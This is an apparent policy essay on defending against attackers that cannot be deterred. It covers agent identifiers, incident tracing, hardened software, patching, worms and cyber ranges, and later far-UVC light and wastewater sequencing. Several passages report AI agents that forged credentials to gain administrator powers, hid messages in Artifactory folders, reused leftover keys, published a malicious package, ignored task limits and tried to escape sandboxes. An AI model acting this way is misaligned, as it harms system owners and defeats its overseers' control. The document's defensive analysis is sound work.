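Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents carry a lasting digital credential whenever they deal with critical infrastructure, such as a power company. A malicious agent is unlikely to volunteer for one, but if honest agents carry them, agents without one will stand out.

Suppose a power company receives 10,000 visits from agents in a day, and 10 of them, or one in 1,000, are malicious. If 99% of the honest visits carry an identifier and none of the malicious ones do, about 110 visits lack one, and roughly one in 11 of those is malicious. The company could inspect all 110, or it could refuse them, which would work even against an agent that can't be deterred.

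The method fails if a malicious agent can pass as a human visitor or obtain an honest agent's identifier. OpenAI's incident suggests that the second is a serious risk. In June 2026, one of its agents sent Artifactory a forged digital pass with an invalid signature. A flaw in how Artifactory checked the pass made it return a valid one with an administrator's powers, so identity checks can fail even when the cryptography is sound.

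Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require critical infrastructure operators to use identifiers, or reward them for doing so, and to agree on a common standard before companies settle on incompatible ones. They also recommend research into runtime attestation, which proves that the running software is the software the credential describes. Without that proof, an agent that someone has altered could still have a genuine identifier.

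### Tracing an attack without punishing anyone

Tracing an attack can show people what to switch off, even if no penalty follows. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that its models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory folders that the agents had used for messages. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, though it found and shut down one more version on July 29. These steps didn't require proof that would satisfy a court, but they did require finding the principal, because only OpenAI could withdraw the model.

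No principal could do this with a rogue agent, so defenders would have to find its machines one by one. Speed then matters more than certainty. The Hugging Face agents went from one compromised program to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, but the two companies did not link the attack to OpenAI until a week after it ended. Defenders also have to remove what an agent leaves behind. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key and forgery code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access.

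Defenders can also warn others without knowing who the attacker is. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access keys while the attacker was still unknown. In one of Anthropic's incidents, described by Lemieux and Abouzeid, a Claude model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. The computers' owners needed to know which package it was more urgently than which model had published it. But such warnings may go out of date sooner if agents change their methods at every step. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose an international exchange where AI companies, cloud companies and other operators would share signs of an attack that none of them could recognize alone.

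Tracing the path of an attack also shows what to repair. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses that had let the agents in before it knew whose agents they were, and the repair should keep out other attackers who try the same route. But a repair may not protect for long if the software has other flaws. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory on July 5 and 6 and reported the flaw to the company that makes it, but by July 8 agents had found another way to reach the internet.

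## Does hardened software hold against machine attackers?

Hardening software means removing the errors, connections and permissions that an attacker could exploit. It works just as well against an attacker with nothing to lose. But OpenAI's agents got around a repaired weakness in about two days, and a machine can search for the next weakness day and night. Hardening that only makes an attack difficult may therefore not stop a machine attacker for long. Some methods make a whole kind of attack impossible, as long as certain assumptions hold.

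### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it prevents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Errors that let an attacker read or overwrite a program's memory | The compiler, and any older code underneath, is sound |
| Formal verification | Any behavior that the specification forbids | The specification is right and the hardware behaves as described |
| Isolation | An intruder in one program reaching the others | The barrier has no flaws, and nobody has left a way around it |
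| Least privilege | A stolen account or hijacked program doing more than its job requires | Somebody knows what each job requires |
| Finding and patching flaws | Attacks through the particular flaws that defenders find | Defenders find them first, users install the fix, and the fix comes from a trustworthy source |

In older programming languages such as C, a mistake can let a program write past the end of the memory reserved for some data, or use memory it has already given up. An attacker who controls what gets written can often make the program run the attacker's instructions. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects nearly all code that could make these memory errors, although programmers can switch off some of its checks in sections they mark as unsafe. Rust does not prevent logic errors, such as failing to check a digital pass properly. An error of this kind let an OpenAI agent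 turn a forged pass into an administrator's.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program does what a written specification says. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced one in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. The proof covers every possible input, including those no tester would think of. But it assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and in January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the shortcuts processors take to save time and can leak secrets even from software without errors. A specification can also leave something out. If it requires a door to open during a fire alarm and doesn't mention burglars, a verified program will let in a burglar who sets off the alarm.

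Proofs also take a lot of work. Klein's team spent about 20 person-years verifying a version of seL4 with about 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, a million lines would take roughly 2,300 person-years, so engineers usually verify a small core and use it to isolate everything else. AI could greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, because a program can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it.

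Least privilege limits the damage when the other methods fail. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as summarized by CyberMaterial, recommends giving an AI agent the minimum access it needs for the shortest time, with temporary credentials that people can revoke. An intruder who steals such a credential can do little with it, and it may already have expired.

### When another attempt costs almost nothing

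In the attacker's calculation at the start of this discussion, 4% of attempts against the hardened target succeeded. The table shows the probability that an attacker gets in at least once if the attempts are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 98% | Practically certain |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

Making the target 400 times harder to break into therefore protects it only until the attacker can afford many more attempts. At the earlier price of 0.01 per attempt, 10,000 failures would cost 100, as much as a success would earn. An agent that pays for its own computing would roughly break even, but one that runs on stolen processors might ignore this cost.

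Defenders can limit the number of attempts an attacker makes. The NCSC's advice of November 24, 2026, as listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, includes capping the number of requests an account can make and planting decoys that use up an agent's attempts and reveal its presence. If a login page accepts five guesses an hour, 10,000 guesses take 83 days. But if the page applies that limit to each internet address separately, an agent with 1,000 addresses needs only two hours.

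Real attempts are often not independent, which can help the defender. A malicious request that fails because a server doesn't have the flaw will fail every time. If 4% of servers have a flaw, an attacker who tries 100 servers can expect to break into four, while one who tries the same server 100 times still has a 4% chance. Repetition helps more when the attacker can vary the target, the method and the employee who receives a fake email, as AI agents can.

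If a proof shows that software lacks a flaw, an agent won't find that flaw no matter how often it looks. Removing whole classes of flaws is therefore a better defense against a persistent machine than making each attack more laborious.

### Evidence from a helicopter and from Android

The best-known test of verified software used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In a program that began in 2012, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had engineers rebuild the helicopter's software. They used seL4 to put its programs in separate compartments, and wrote some other critical parts with methods that rule out common errors. Professional hackers then had six weeks to attack it, starting with access to the compartment that ran the camera. They could not reach the flight controls. In a later test during a flight, they crashed the camera software, but the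 helicopter flew on normally.

One team's failure to break in over six weeks would be weak evidence by itself, since a machine could try for years. The proof is stronger evidence, and the test checked whether the proof's assumptions held on a real aircraft. But the attackers were human, and an AI might be better at finding a weakness in the hardware or in the parts that nobody verified.

Google reduced memory errors in its Android operating system by introducing fewer new ones. From about 2019, it wrote more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust, and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't drop only because people were finding more flaws of other kinds.

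In November 2025 Google reported one potential memory vulnerability, fixed before release, in about five million lines of Rust. It put the historical rate for C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. The comparison is observational, and attackers have had less time to examine the newer Rust code. But the code's age alone probably doesn't explain a roughly 5,000-fold difference.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

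Most of the world's software will remain in older languages for years, so defenders also have to find its flaws one by one. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered AI systems that searched for flaws in widely used software and repaired them without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws the organizers hadn't planted, and produced patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

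A year later, AI found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On July 30, 2026, researchers at the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools, and 12 days later they identified an exploitable vulnerability. The fix took another 71 days because it required major changes to the program that runs PHP code.

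The repair fixed two flaws, which researchers call PHP2Shell. The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) explains that both are memory errors in the engine, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no flaws. A memory-safe engine might have prevented both. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that by October 23, two days after the fix came out, the PHP project had warned of a related flaw in the repaired versions.

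In a simple model, prevention and repair work best together. If developers add 10 flaws a month and find and fix 20% of the existing ones, the number of flaws settles at 50. If AI doubles the share found to 40%, the number falls to 25. If a memory-safe language instead prevents 70% of new flaws, the number falls to 15. With both, it falls to about eight.

Faster discovery also creates more work for defenders. In October and November 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month, about four times the 2025 average. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of flaws, and he sees no sign that the share is rising. But attackers now need hours or days, rather than months, to start using a flaw. He adds that many flaws reported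 by AI tools are not real or are in software that never connects to the internet, so defenders must work out which ones matter.

### Fixes that nobody installs

A software fix protects a computer only after someone installs it. In *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*, the internet data company IPinfo tracked 87,865 websites that did not yet show a fixed version of PHP on October 22. At hosting companies that update PHP for their customers, 95.6% of the sites showed a fixed version two days after the release. On rented cloud servers, where each owner has to install updates, 12.5% did after two days and 22.7% after two weeks.

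The comparison is imperfect because some servers receive a fix without changing the version number they report. But it suggests that central maintenance can protect nearly everyone within days, including owners who have never heard of the flaw. The internet company Cloudflare began filtering out known PHP2Shell attacks for its customers about nine hours before the public announcement.

Elsewhere, installation of the fix slowed quickly. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that about 32.5 million PHP services still showed a vulnerable version nearly a week after the fix. By then, only about 346,000 were switching to a fixed version each day, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Even if the pace had dropped no further, updating the rest would have taken about three months. About 24 million services ran versions so old that the PHP project offered no finished update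 for them. Part of the problem is money. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* notes that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

Owners also have a reason to wait, because a hasty update can break a working system. Daniel describes a company weighing a 1% chance that a patch breaks something against an attack that could cost $50 million. If a broken system would cost $1 million, installing the patch untested has an expected cost of $10,000. Waiting to test it is cheaper only if the chance of an attack in the meantime is below one in 5,000. Because attackers exploit new flaws within days, fewer companies can assume their risk is that low.

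Three weeks after the fix, the expected disaster had not happened, despite all these unpatched servers. Attackers had made millions of attempts, with only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. A reliable attack is hard because the attacker needs to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server. That protection may be temporary. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security company Trail of Bits claims to have an unpublished exploit that works on ordinary server configurations.

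In Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, Robert Knake, a former US cybersecurity official, proposes that companies should be liable for software failures unless they take basic steps such as using current, secure versions of open-source packages. Companies have something to lose, so the threat of liability would push them to update their software, and the updated software would block the AI agent.

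### Worms that nobody could call off

Defenders have already faced attackers that threats could not deter. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without further instructions, so once it is released, arresting its author doesn't stop it.

Conficker began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. It infected millions of machines. Security companies and internet registries worked together to take control of the web addresses that the worm contacted for instructions. A later version generated 50,000 possible addresses a day to get around this effort. The group largely prevented the worm's creators from using the infected machines, but it did not remove the worm from them. In 2015 Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

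NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, shows the limits of patching. In June 2017 the attackers hid it in an update for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, so the first victims were infected by installing an update. It then spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March. It also collected passwords from each infected computer and used them to log in to others, including fully patched ones. A single administrator's password could give it access to an entire network. Nobody found a kill switch like the one that slowed WannaCry, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya spread mainly within connected company networks, so dividing those networks and restricting administrators' accounts would have contained it better than patching alone.

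Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that every copy of a worm follows the same plan, so one patch or one recognizable trace can stop them all. AI agents may not share this weakness, because an agent that adapts at each step could try the flaw, then the password, then a message to an employee. Defenders also have less time than they did in 2008. Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the PHP flaws on October 17, four days before the fix existed.

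### Practice networks without guards

Researchers test such multi-step attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could each carry out a 32-step intrusion from start to finish without human help. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note the institute's warning that this showed success only against small, weakly defended networks. The ranges had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

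If active defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps, only 19% of otherwise perfect intrusions would reach the end. But unless the defenders learned from earlier attempts and closed the route, an agent that tried 10 times would still have an 88% chance of finishing at least once, so catching an intruder is most valuable when it leads to a repair.

The models are improving quickly. In 2023 AI systems could barely complete the institute's apprentice-level tasks. By 2026 the best ones completed nearly all of those and up to 73% of the expert-level tasks. RUSI, a British defense think tank, also cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of authorized break-in on a live company network. These results give reason to doubt that the models succeed only because the practice networks are weak.

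### Weak passwords and open connections

Most attackers don't need rare flaws. The NCSC's annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Two of these, phishing and misuse of genuine accounts, succeed even if the software has no errors. Better code would stop some attacks of the other two kinds, which target public applications and remote access services.

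Criminals have begun to automate these simple methods. ARTEX and similar programs use a team of AI agents to test a network's security, and one security company has counted more than 8,000 computers running them. A weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. The NCSC says the attackers who use these programs rely on leaked passwords and faulty settings. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that they were not using new memory errors or known flaws that owners had failed to patch. Changing a default password therefore protects against such attacks better than rewriting a program in Rust.

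The agents that attacked real systems during tests in 2026 also used a mixture of rare flaws and easy openings. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that in every group of incidents they studied, an agent's permitted route was blocked and an illegitimate one was available. Four kinds of safeguard failed repeatedly:

- Isolation, when a supposedly closed test network kept a connection to a shared service or to the internet.
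- Control of credentials, when people left working passwords and keys where agents could find them.
- Monitoring, when an alert reached staff who did not stop the test.
- Instructions, when a model understood the limits of its task and ignored them.

Human review worked in the clearest case, when a maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, reports that the UK institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage in its tests. But an agent that keeps submitting malicious code may eventually get some past a reviewer, just as it could eventually get past an identity check. In October, after agents in security tests tried to escape their sandboxes, OpenAI moved to isolate its most advanced models more strictly by training them offline.

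### The NCSC's warning and the replies

Attackers may be able to use AI more freely than defenders, even if both have the same models. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, called this an "inconvenient truth" in September 2026. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he expects the threat from AI attacks to grow and thinks automated defense may struggle to keep up, mainly for organizational reasons. A defender's agent could shut down the hospital it is protecting by blocking the wrong connection, a risk attackers don't face when their agents break things in someone else's network.

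Chismon recommends starting with the least risky actions, which often means letting AI advise a human. He also wants research into proving that an action is safe, for example by showing every network connection that a program could make. If AI could do that reliably, defenders could block all other connections automatically.

Global Security Mag collected replies, mostly from people at companies that sell security products. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that attackers can't release an agent and leave it unsupervised, because it might hit the wrong target or expose them to arrest. He says defenders risk only an outage or a lawsuit, and could move faster by approving some reversible actions in advance. His point about arrest is a good answer for human criminals, but a rogue agent can't be arrested, so Chismon's warning applies to it in full.

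Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security describes a demonstration in which her company's testing tool and an AI programmer reduced the number of critical flaws from 10 to zero in four rounds. That shows repair can be quick when nothing obstructs it, which is the condition Chismon doubts. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more pessimistic and thinks every additional service gives AI more to search for weaknesses, which is a reason to run less software as well as better software.

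Other experts expect the advantage to shift over time. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that attackers have the advantage in the near term, but that it may shift toward defenders if investment and coordination continue. Daniel hopes that AI will remove most flaws from new software before anyone uses it, while old software goes out of use. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, predicted in 2025 that organizations unable to use AI for defense would suffer "quite a painful correction" before the country ended up better off, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its security tools for organizations with few resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. This could ease the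 correction for those organizations if they have staff to act on the results.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that there is a single answer. He lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. One argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and one for defenders is that an attacker must get through every defense. Both can be true, depending on the target. An agent that wants any hospital's data needs only one careless hospital out of thousands, while an agent that wants a particular hospital's data has to get past all of that hospital's defenses.

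### Tests that would settle the question

Researchers could build the same practice network in several versions: one with ordinary software, one fully patched, one in memory-safe languages, and one with a verified core and strict limits on access. They could then have the same agent attack each version with increasing computing budgets, with and without active defenders. The share of successful break-ins should keep rising with the budget if hardening only makes attacks take more work, and level off if hardening removes opportunities to break in.

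Even after 3,000 failed attacks in a row, the chance of success per attempt could still be nearly 0.1%, and at that rate an agent with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly get in. Only a proof can justify a claim that the chance is zero, so the tests should concentrate on the proof's assumptions, especially those about the hardware and the openings between compartments.

It is easier to measure whether AI can exhaust the supply of flaws. Two teams could search the same program separately. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50 and 20 appear on both lists, the program probably has about 100 (40 × 50 ÷ 20), of which 30 remain unknown. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, another security company, discovered the PHP flaws independently, which hints that such overlap may be common. But teams that use similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the estimate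 of remaining flaws too low.

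## Do far-UVC light and metagenomic surveillance work whoever attacks?

Threats don't deter a virus, so public health services have always relied on measures that prevent infections or give early warning of them. These measures work the same way whether a germ came from an animal, a laboratory accident, a terrorist or an AI agent. An attack differs from a natural outbreak in that the attacker can choose the germ and where to release it.

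In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt predicts that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people will be able to get the information they need to start a pandemic alone. He would delay such attacks with threats, such as liability, and barriers, such as DNA synthesis screening. The rest of his plan, which doesn't depend on deterring attackers, aims to detect new germs reliably and prevent nearly all infections, while keeping food, water, power, policing and healthcare going.

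### Why 222-nanometre light harms germs but barely reaches living cells

Researchers showed in the 1940s that ultraviolet light at 254 nanometres can disinfect air. That light also injures skin and eyes, so engineers aimed it above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps can light the whole room because proteins absorb their 222-nanometre light so strongly that most of it stops in the dead outer layer of the skin or in the film of tears over the eye. A virus is roughly a hundred times narrower than a human cell, so the light passes through it.

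The two wavelengths also seem to damage viruses differently. Light at 254 nanometres mainly damages a virus's genes directly, whereas at 222 nanometres the virus's proteins probably absorb most of the energy and pass the damage on to the genes (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024, *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*). Every virus has both proteins and genes, so a lamp, unlike a vaccine, doesn't need to be redesigned for a new virus.

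Viruses differ in how much far-UVC light they can withstand. In a small laboratory chamber, Buonanno's team inactivated 90% of airborne influenza virus with 0.11 millijoules per square centimetre. The same reduction took 0.19 for a human coronavirus and 0.98 for mouse norovirus. For comparison, an international body recommends that people receive no more than 23 millijoules per square centimetre in eight hours. A US body allows 160 for the eyes and 480 for the skin.

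Engineers compare lamps with ventilation by counting air changes per hour, where one air change is a supply of clean air equal to the room's volume. If a lamp delivers the international limit evenly over eight hours, the laboratory figures imply that it inactivates influenza virus as fast as about 58 air changes an hour would remove it, and mouse norovirus as fast as about seven.

*222 nm Far‐UVC from filtered Krypton‐Chloride excimer lamps does not cause eye irritation when deployed in a simulated office environment* provides reassuring evidence about short-term comfort, but it can't rule out harm from decades of exposure.

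### From a test chamber to a room full of mouse cages

Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, continuously released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* into the air. Lamps operating within the international exposure limit reduced the live airborne bacteria by 92%, which Physics World's *Far-UVC light zaps airborne pathogens in realistic conditions* equates to 35 air changes an hour. At a brighter setting within the US limits, the reduction was more than 98%, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. *Exploring Far-UVC* notes that US health officials recommend at least five air changes an hour in ordinary buildings, and that operating theatres need only 20.

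These figures come from the ratio v/(v + u), the share of germs left in the air when ventilation provides v air changes an hour and the light adds the equivalent of u more. The chamber had about three air changes an hour, so adding the equivalent of 35 leaves 3/38, or 8%.

Testing lamps in an occupied room is harder, because researchers can't release a dangerous virus among people, and natural levels of airborne virus vary from minute to minute. Buonanno and colleagues avoided these problems by testing lamps in a room at Columbia University where staff empty the cages of laboratory mice. The used bedding releases large amounts of mouse norovirus, which is harmless to humans. For four months, they switched four ceiling lamps on and off in alternate weeks while the staff worked as usual. With the lamps on, the air contained 99.8% less infectious virus.

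The result comes from only 20 measurements, 12 with the lamps on and eight with them off, but the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Its size is harder to explain. The room already had 36 air changes an hour, so a 412-fold reduction would make the lamps equivalent to about 14,800 more. The researchers thought poor air mixing had inflated that figure and estimated 1,480 to 2,960 instead. If their laboratory figures were right, even 1,480 would require much more light than they measured in the room. The virus may be more vulnerable when it tumbles through a real room. The study is good evidence that far-UVC works around people, but its results aren't a reliable basis for deciding how many lamps a classroom needs.

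People's breath also differs from dust from mouse bedding. Blueprint Biosecurity, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, is giving about $1 million to two teams to test far-UVC on aerosols from people, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025). One team will study influenza and the virus that causes Covid-19.

### What cleaner air does to the risk of infection

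The Wells-Riley formula converts clean air into a chance of infection:

P = 1 − exp(−Iqbt/Q)

P is the chance that a person in the room becomes infected. I is the number of infectious people present, q the number of infectious doses each of them breathes out per hour, b the volume of air a person breathes in per hour, t the time in hours, and Q the volume of clean air supplied per hour. An infectious dose here is the amount that would infect about 63% of people if each of them inhaled it.

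In steady, well-mixed air, each cubic metre contains Iq/Q doses, so a person who breathes bt cubic metres inhales Iqbt/Q doses on average. The number each person inhales varies randomly around that average, and the exponential gives the share of people who escape infection.

Suppose one infectious person spends an hour with others in a room of 150 cubic metres, and each person breathes 0.5 cubic metres of air an hour. Two air changes an hour supply 300 cubic metres of clean air, and 12 supply 1,800.

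| Doses emitted per hour | Risk with 2 air changes | Risk with 12 air changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 57% | 13% |

Cleaner air prevents most of the infections in both rows. With 29 other people in the room, the expected number of new infections falls from about one to 0.16 in the first row, and from 16 to four in the second. But an outbreak keeps growing as long as each case causes more than one other. The room would need 50 air changes to cut the risk at 500 doses an hour to 3.3%. Far-UVC works the same way whoever releases a germ, but how well it protects people depends on how much of the germ is in the air.

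The risk also builds over time. If the person emitting 20 doses an hour shares the room with a colleague for a 40-hour week, the colleague's risk is 74% with two air changes and 20% with 12. The formula assumes well-mixed air, so it underestimates the risk to somebody sitting face to face with the infectious person and inhaling that person's breath before the light has had time to work.

### Results from nursing homes

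Reducing airborne germs should reduce disease, but trials have not yet established by how much. The most encouraging result for far-UVC comes from *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 Danish nursing homes: ten without lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. After adjustment for age, residents of the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. In the home that also had lamps in bedrooms, the reduction was 31%, with an uncertainty range that included no benefit and even harm.

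The home with more lamps did worse than the other, so the light probably did not cause the whole difference. With only one home in each group, a winter with few infections at one of them could produce the pattern. The home with fewer lamps also had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily, and the researchers did not assign homes at random. They also counted urinary infections, which cleaner air might not prevent. The paper lists the lamp manufacturer among its affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

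Randomized evidence so far comes from ultraviolet technology older than far-UVC. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) put ultraviolet air purifiers in the shared areas of four Australian care homes and switched them on and off in six-week periods. They recorded 248 respiratory infections with the devices off and 227 with them on. After adjustment, there were 9% fewer infections with the devices on, with a plausible range from 23% fewer to 9% more. A later analysis of the trend over 110 weeks found 12% fewer, but it was not part of the trial's original plan.

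A small effect is plausible even if the devices clean the air well, because residents also infect each other in bedrooms, which had no devices in the trial. If a third of infections happened in shared areas and the devices prevented 30% of those, total infections would fall by only 10%.

Cornille, Luneau and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter trial in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*. They installed 848 devices in 12 French nursing homes and fitted some with hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so neither residents nor staff knew which ones worked. The trial's second and final winter ended in April 2026. The trial tests conventional ultraviolet light, so even a clear result would not show how well far-UVC works.

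### Ozone and cost

Far-UVC splits oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms form ozone, which irritates the lungs. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues measured ozone in a small conference room with only 1.3 air changes an hour (*Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, 2025). Four powerful lamps raised it 5 to 10 parts per billion above the background. The US limit for outdoor air is 70 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours.

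The researchers reported no significant change in ozone with the single lamp that the manufacturer recommends for such a room, though there may have been a small increase. On average, ozone in the room was 3.4 parts per billion lower than in the lounge outside with the lamp off, but only 0.6 lower with it on. Fine particles, which ozone can help create, did not clearly increase in either test. More ventilation would reduce the ozone, as would using no more light than the room needs.

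At 2026 prices, the cheapest far-UVC fixture costs about $500, and a more established model about $2,500. Lighting software predicts that the $500 fixture would provide about ten equivalent air changes an hour in a 75-cubic-metre room, averaged over five years of working hours. A good air filter costs about the same for that much cleaning, but is so noisy at full power that people switch it off. Lamps are silent and have a larger cost advantage in big halls, where their light travels further before hitting a wall.

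The room in the Wells-Riley example would probably need two of the cheap fixtures to go from two air changes to 12. Equipping a million such rooms would then cost $1 billion before installation. A rich country could afford that, but it would be hard to justify to a school board on the evidence of one small Danish trial. Filters may be a better purchase in places with smoke or dust, which ultraviolet light doesn't remove.

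### How sequencing finds a germ that nobody is looking for

An ordinary laboratory test for a virus uses PCR, a method that copies a genetic sequence chosen in advance, so it finds only what somebody thought to look for. Metagenomic surveillance has no such fixed target. A typical system works in five steps:

1. Staff collect sewage from a treatment plant or an aircraft, or nasal swabs from volunteers.
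2. A laboratory concentrates the sample and extracts the genetic material.
3. A sequencing machine reads hundreds of millions of short fragments or more.
4. Software compares the fragments with known genomes and flags anything suspicious, such as an unexpected combination of sequences or a virus that becomes more common every week.
5. Specialists check the finding, repeat the test and decide whether to alert health officials.

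Sewage includes material from people who feel well or never see a doctor, so surveillance doesn't depend on patients falling ill first. But most of the genetic material sequenced comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. Psomopoulos (2026) also lists sample variability and the need for skilled staff as difficulties.

### How many people catch a virus before the alarm

Estimates depend mainly on where the system takes samples. In 2022, Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues modeled a hospital network called Threat Net. They estimated that sequencing samples from emergency patients at hospitals covering 30% of the US population would have a 95% chance of detecting a virus like the one that causes Covid-19 after about 79 infections nationwide. This estimate assumes that some of those infected soon become ill enough to go to hospital.

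Wastewater sequencing needs more infections to detect a virus, because each person's contribution is so diluted. *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*, from the US nonprofit SecureBio, introduces a statistical model of the method's sensitivity. SecureBio compares the share of sequenced fragments that come from a virus with the number of people who had it at the time. That share differs greatly between viruses, and between laboratories that prepare samples differently, so no single percentage applies to every outbreak.

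Suppose that when 1% of a city's people catch a virus in a week, one fragment in 10 million in its sewage comes from that virus. Suppose also that infections double every week, and that the software raises an alarm once it finds ten such fragments. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a week would then find ten when 0.1% of people catch the virus in a week. Counting the earlier weeks (0.05%, 0.025% and so on), 0.2% of people would have been infected by then. The table gives this total for other amounts of sequencing, and for delays between collecting the sample and raising the alarm.

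| Fragments read per week | No delay | One-week delay | Three-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2% | 4% | 16% |
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 10 billion | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.16% |

Reading ten times as many fragments lets the laboratory raise the alarm at a tenth as many infections. Cutting the delay from three weeks to one helps as much as reading four times as many fragments, and it may be cheaper. In *NAO Updates, July 2025*, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's detection project, puts the cost of sequencing on its usual Illumina machines at about $3 per billion genetic letters. At about 300 letters a pair, a billion pairs of fragments would cost about $900. Sequencing on portable Nanopore machines, which can deliver results while they run, costs about 100 times as much per letter.

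### Surveillance networks in 2026

SecureBio Detection, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, helps run CASPER, a network that sequences wastewater across the United States. According to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), the network has released data from 1,206 samples, collected at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. That averages about 45 samples per site, or fewer than one every two weeks, although some sites may have joined late. The project has also sequenced weekly samples from US military facilities. *NAO Updates, January 2025* (2025) mentions work with a program of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that tests international travelers.

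Lungfish, an academic project that sequences wastewater and air, reported in 2025 that it had more than 20 wastewater sites, eight of which shared their data publicly. The CDC's national wastewater system covers far more places, but it mainly tests for particular viruses. In Britain, a government program called mSCAPE pools metagenomic data from hospital patients. It should pick up severe disease well, but it depends on people seeking care.

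Delays remain a problem. One summary on a virus dashboard from DHO Lab, a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, listed three sites as two weeks behind and three as one week behind. In the example above, a two-week delay would quadruple the number of people infected before the alarm. SecureBio is trying to automate everything from importing the data to writing reports for its partners. It has cut one slow step, a search for fragments that join unrelated sequences, from hours to a few minutes.

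### An alarm protects nobody until people act

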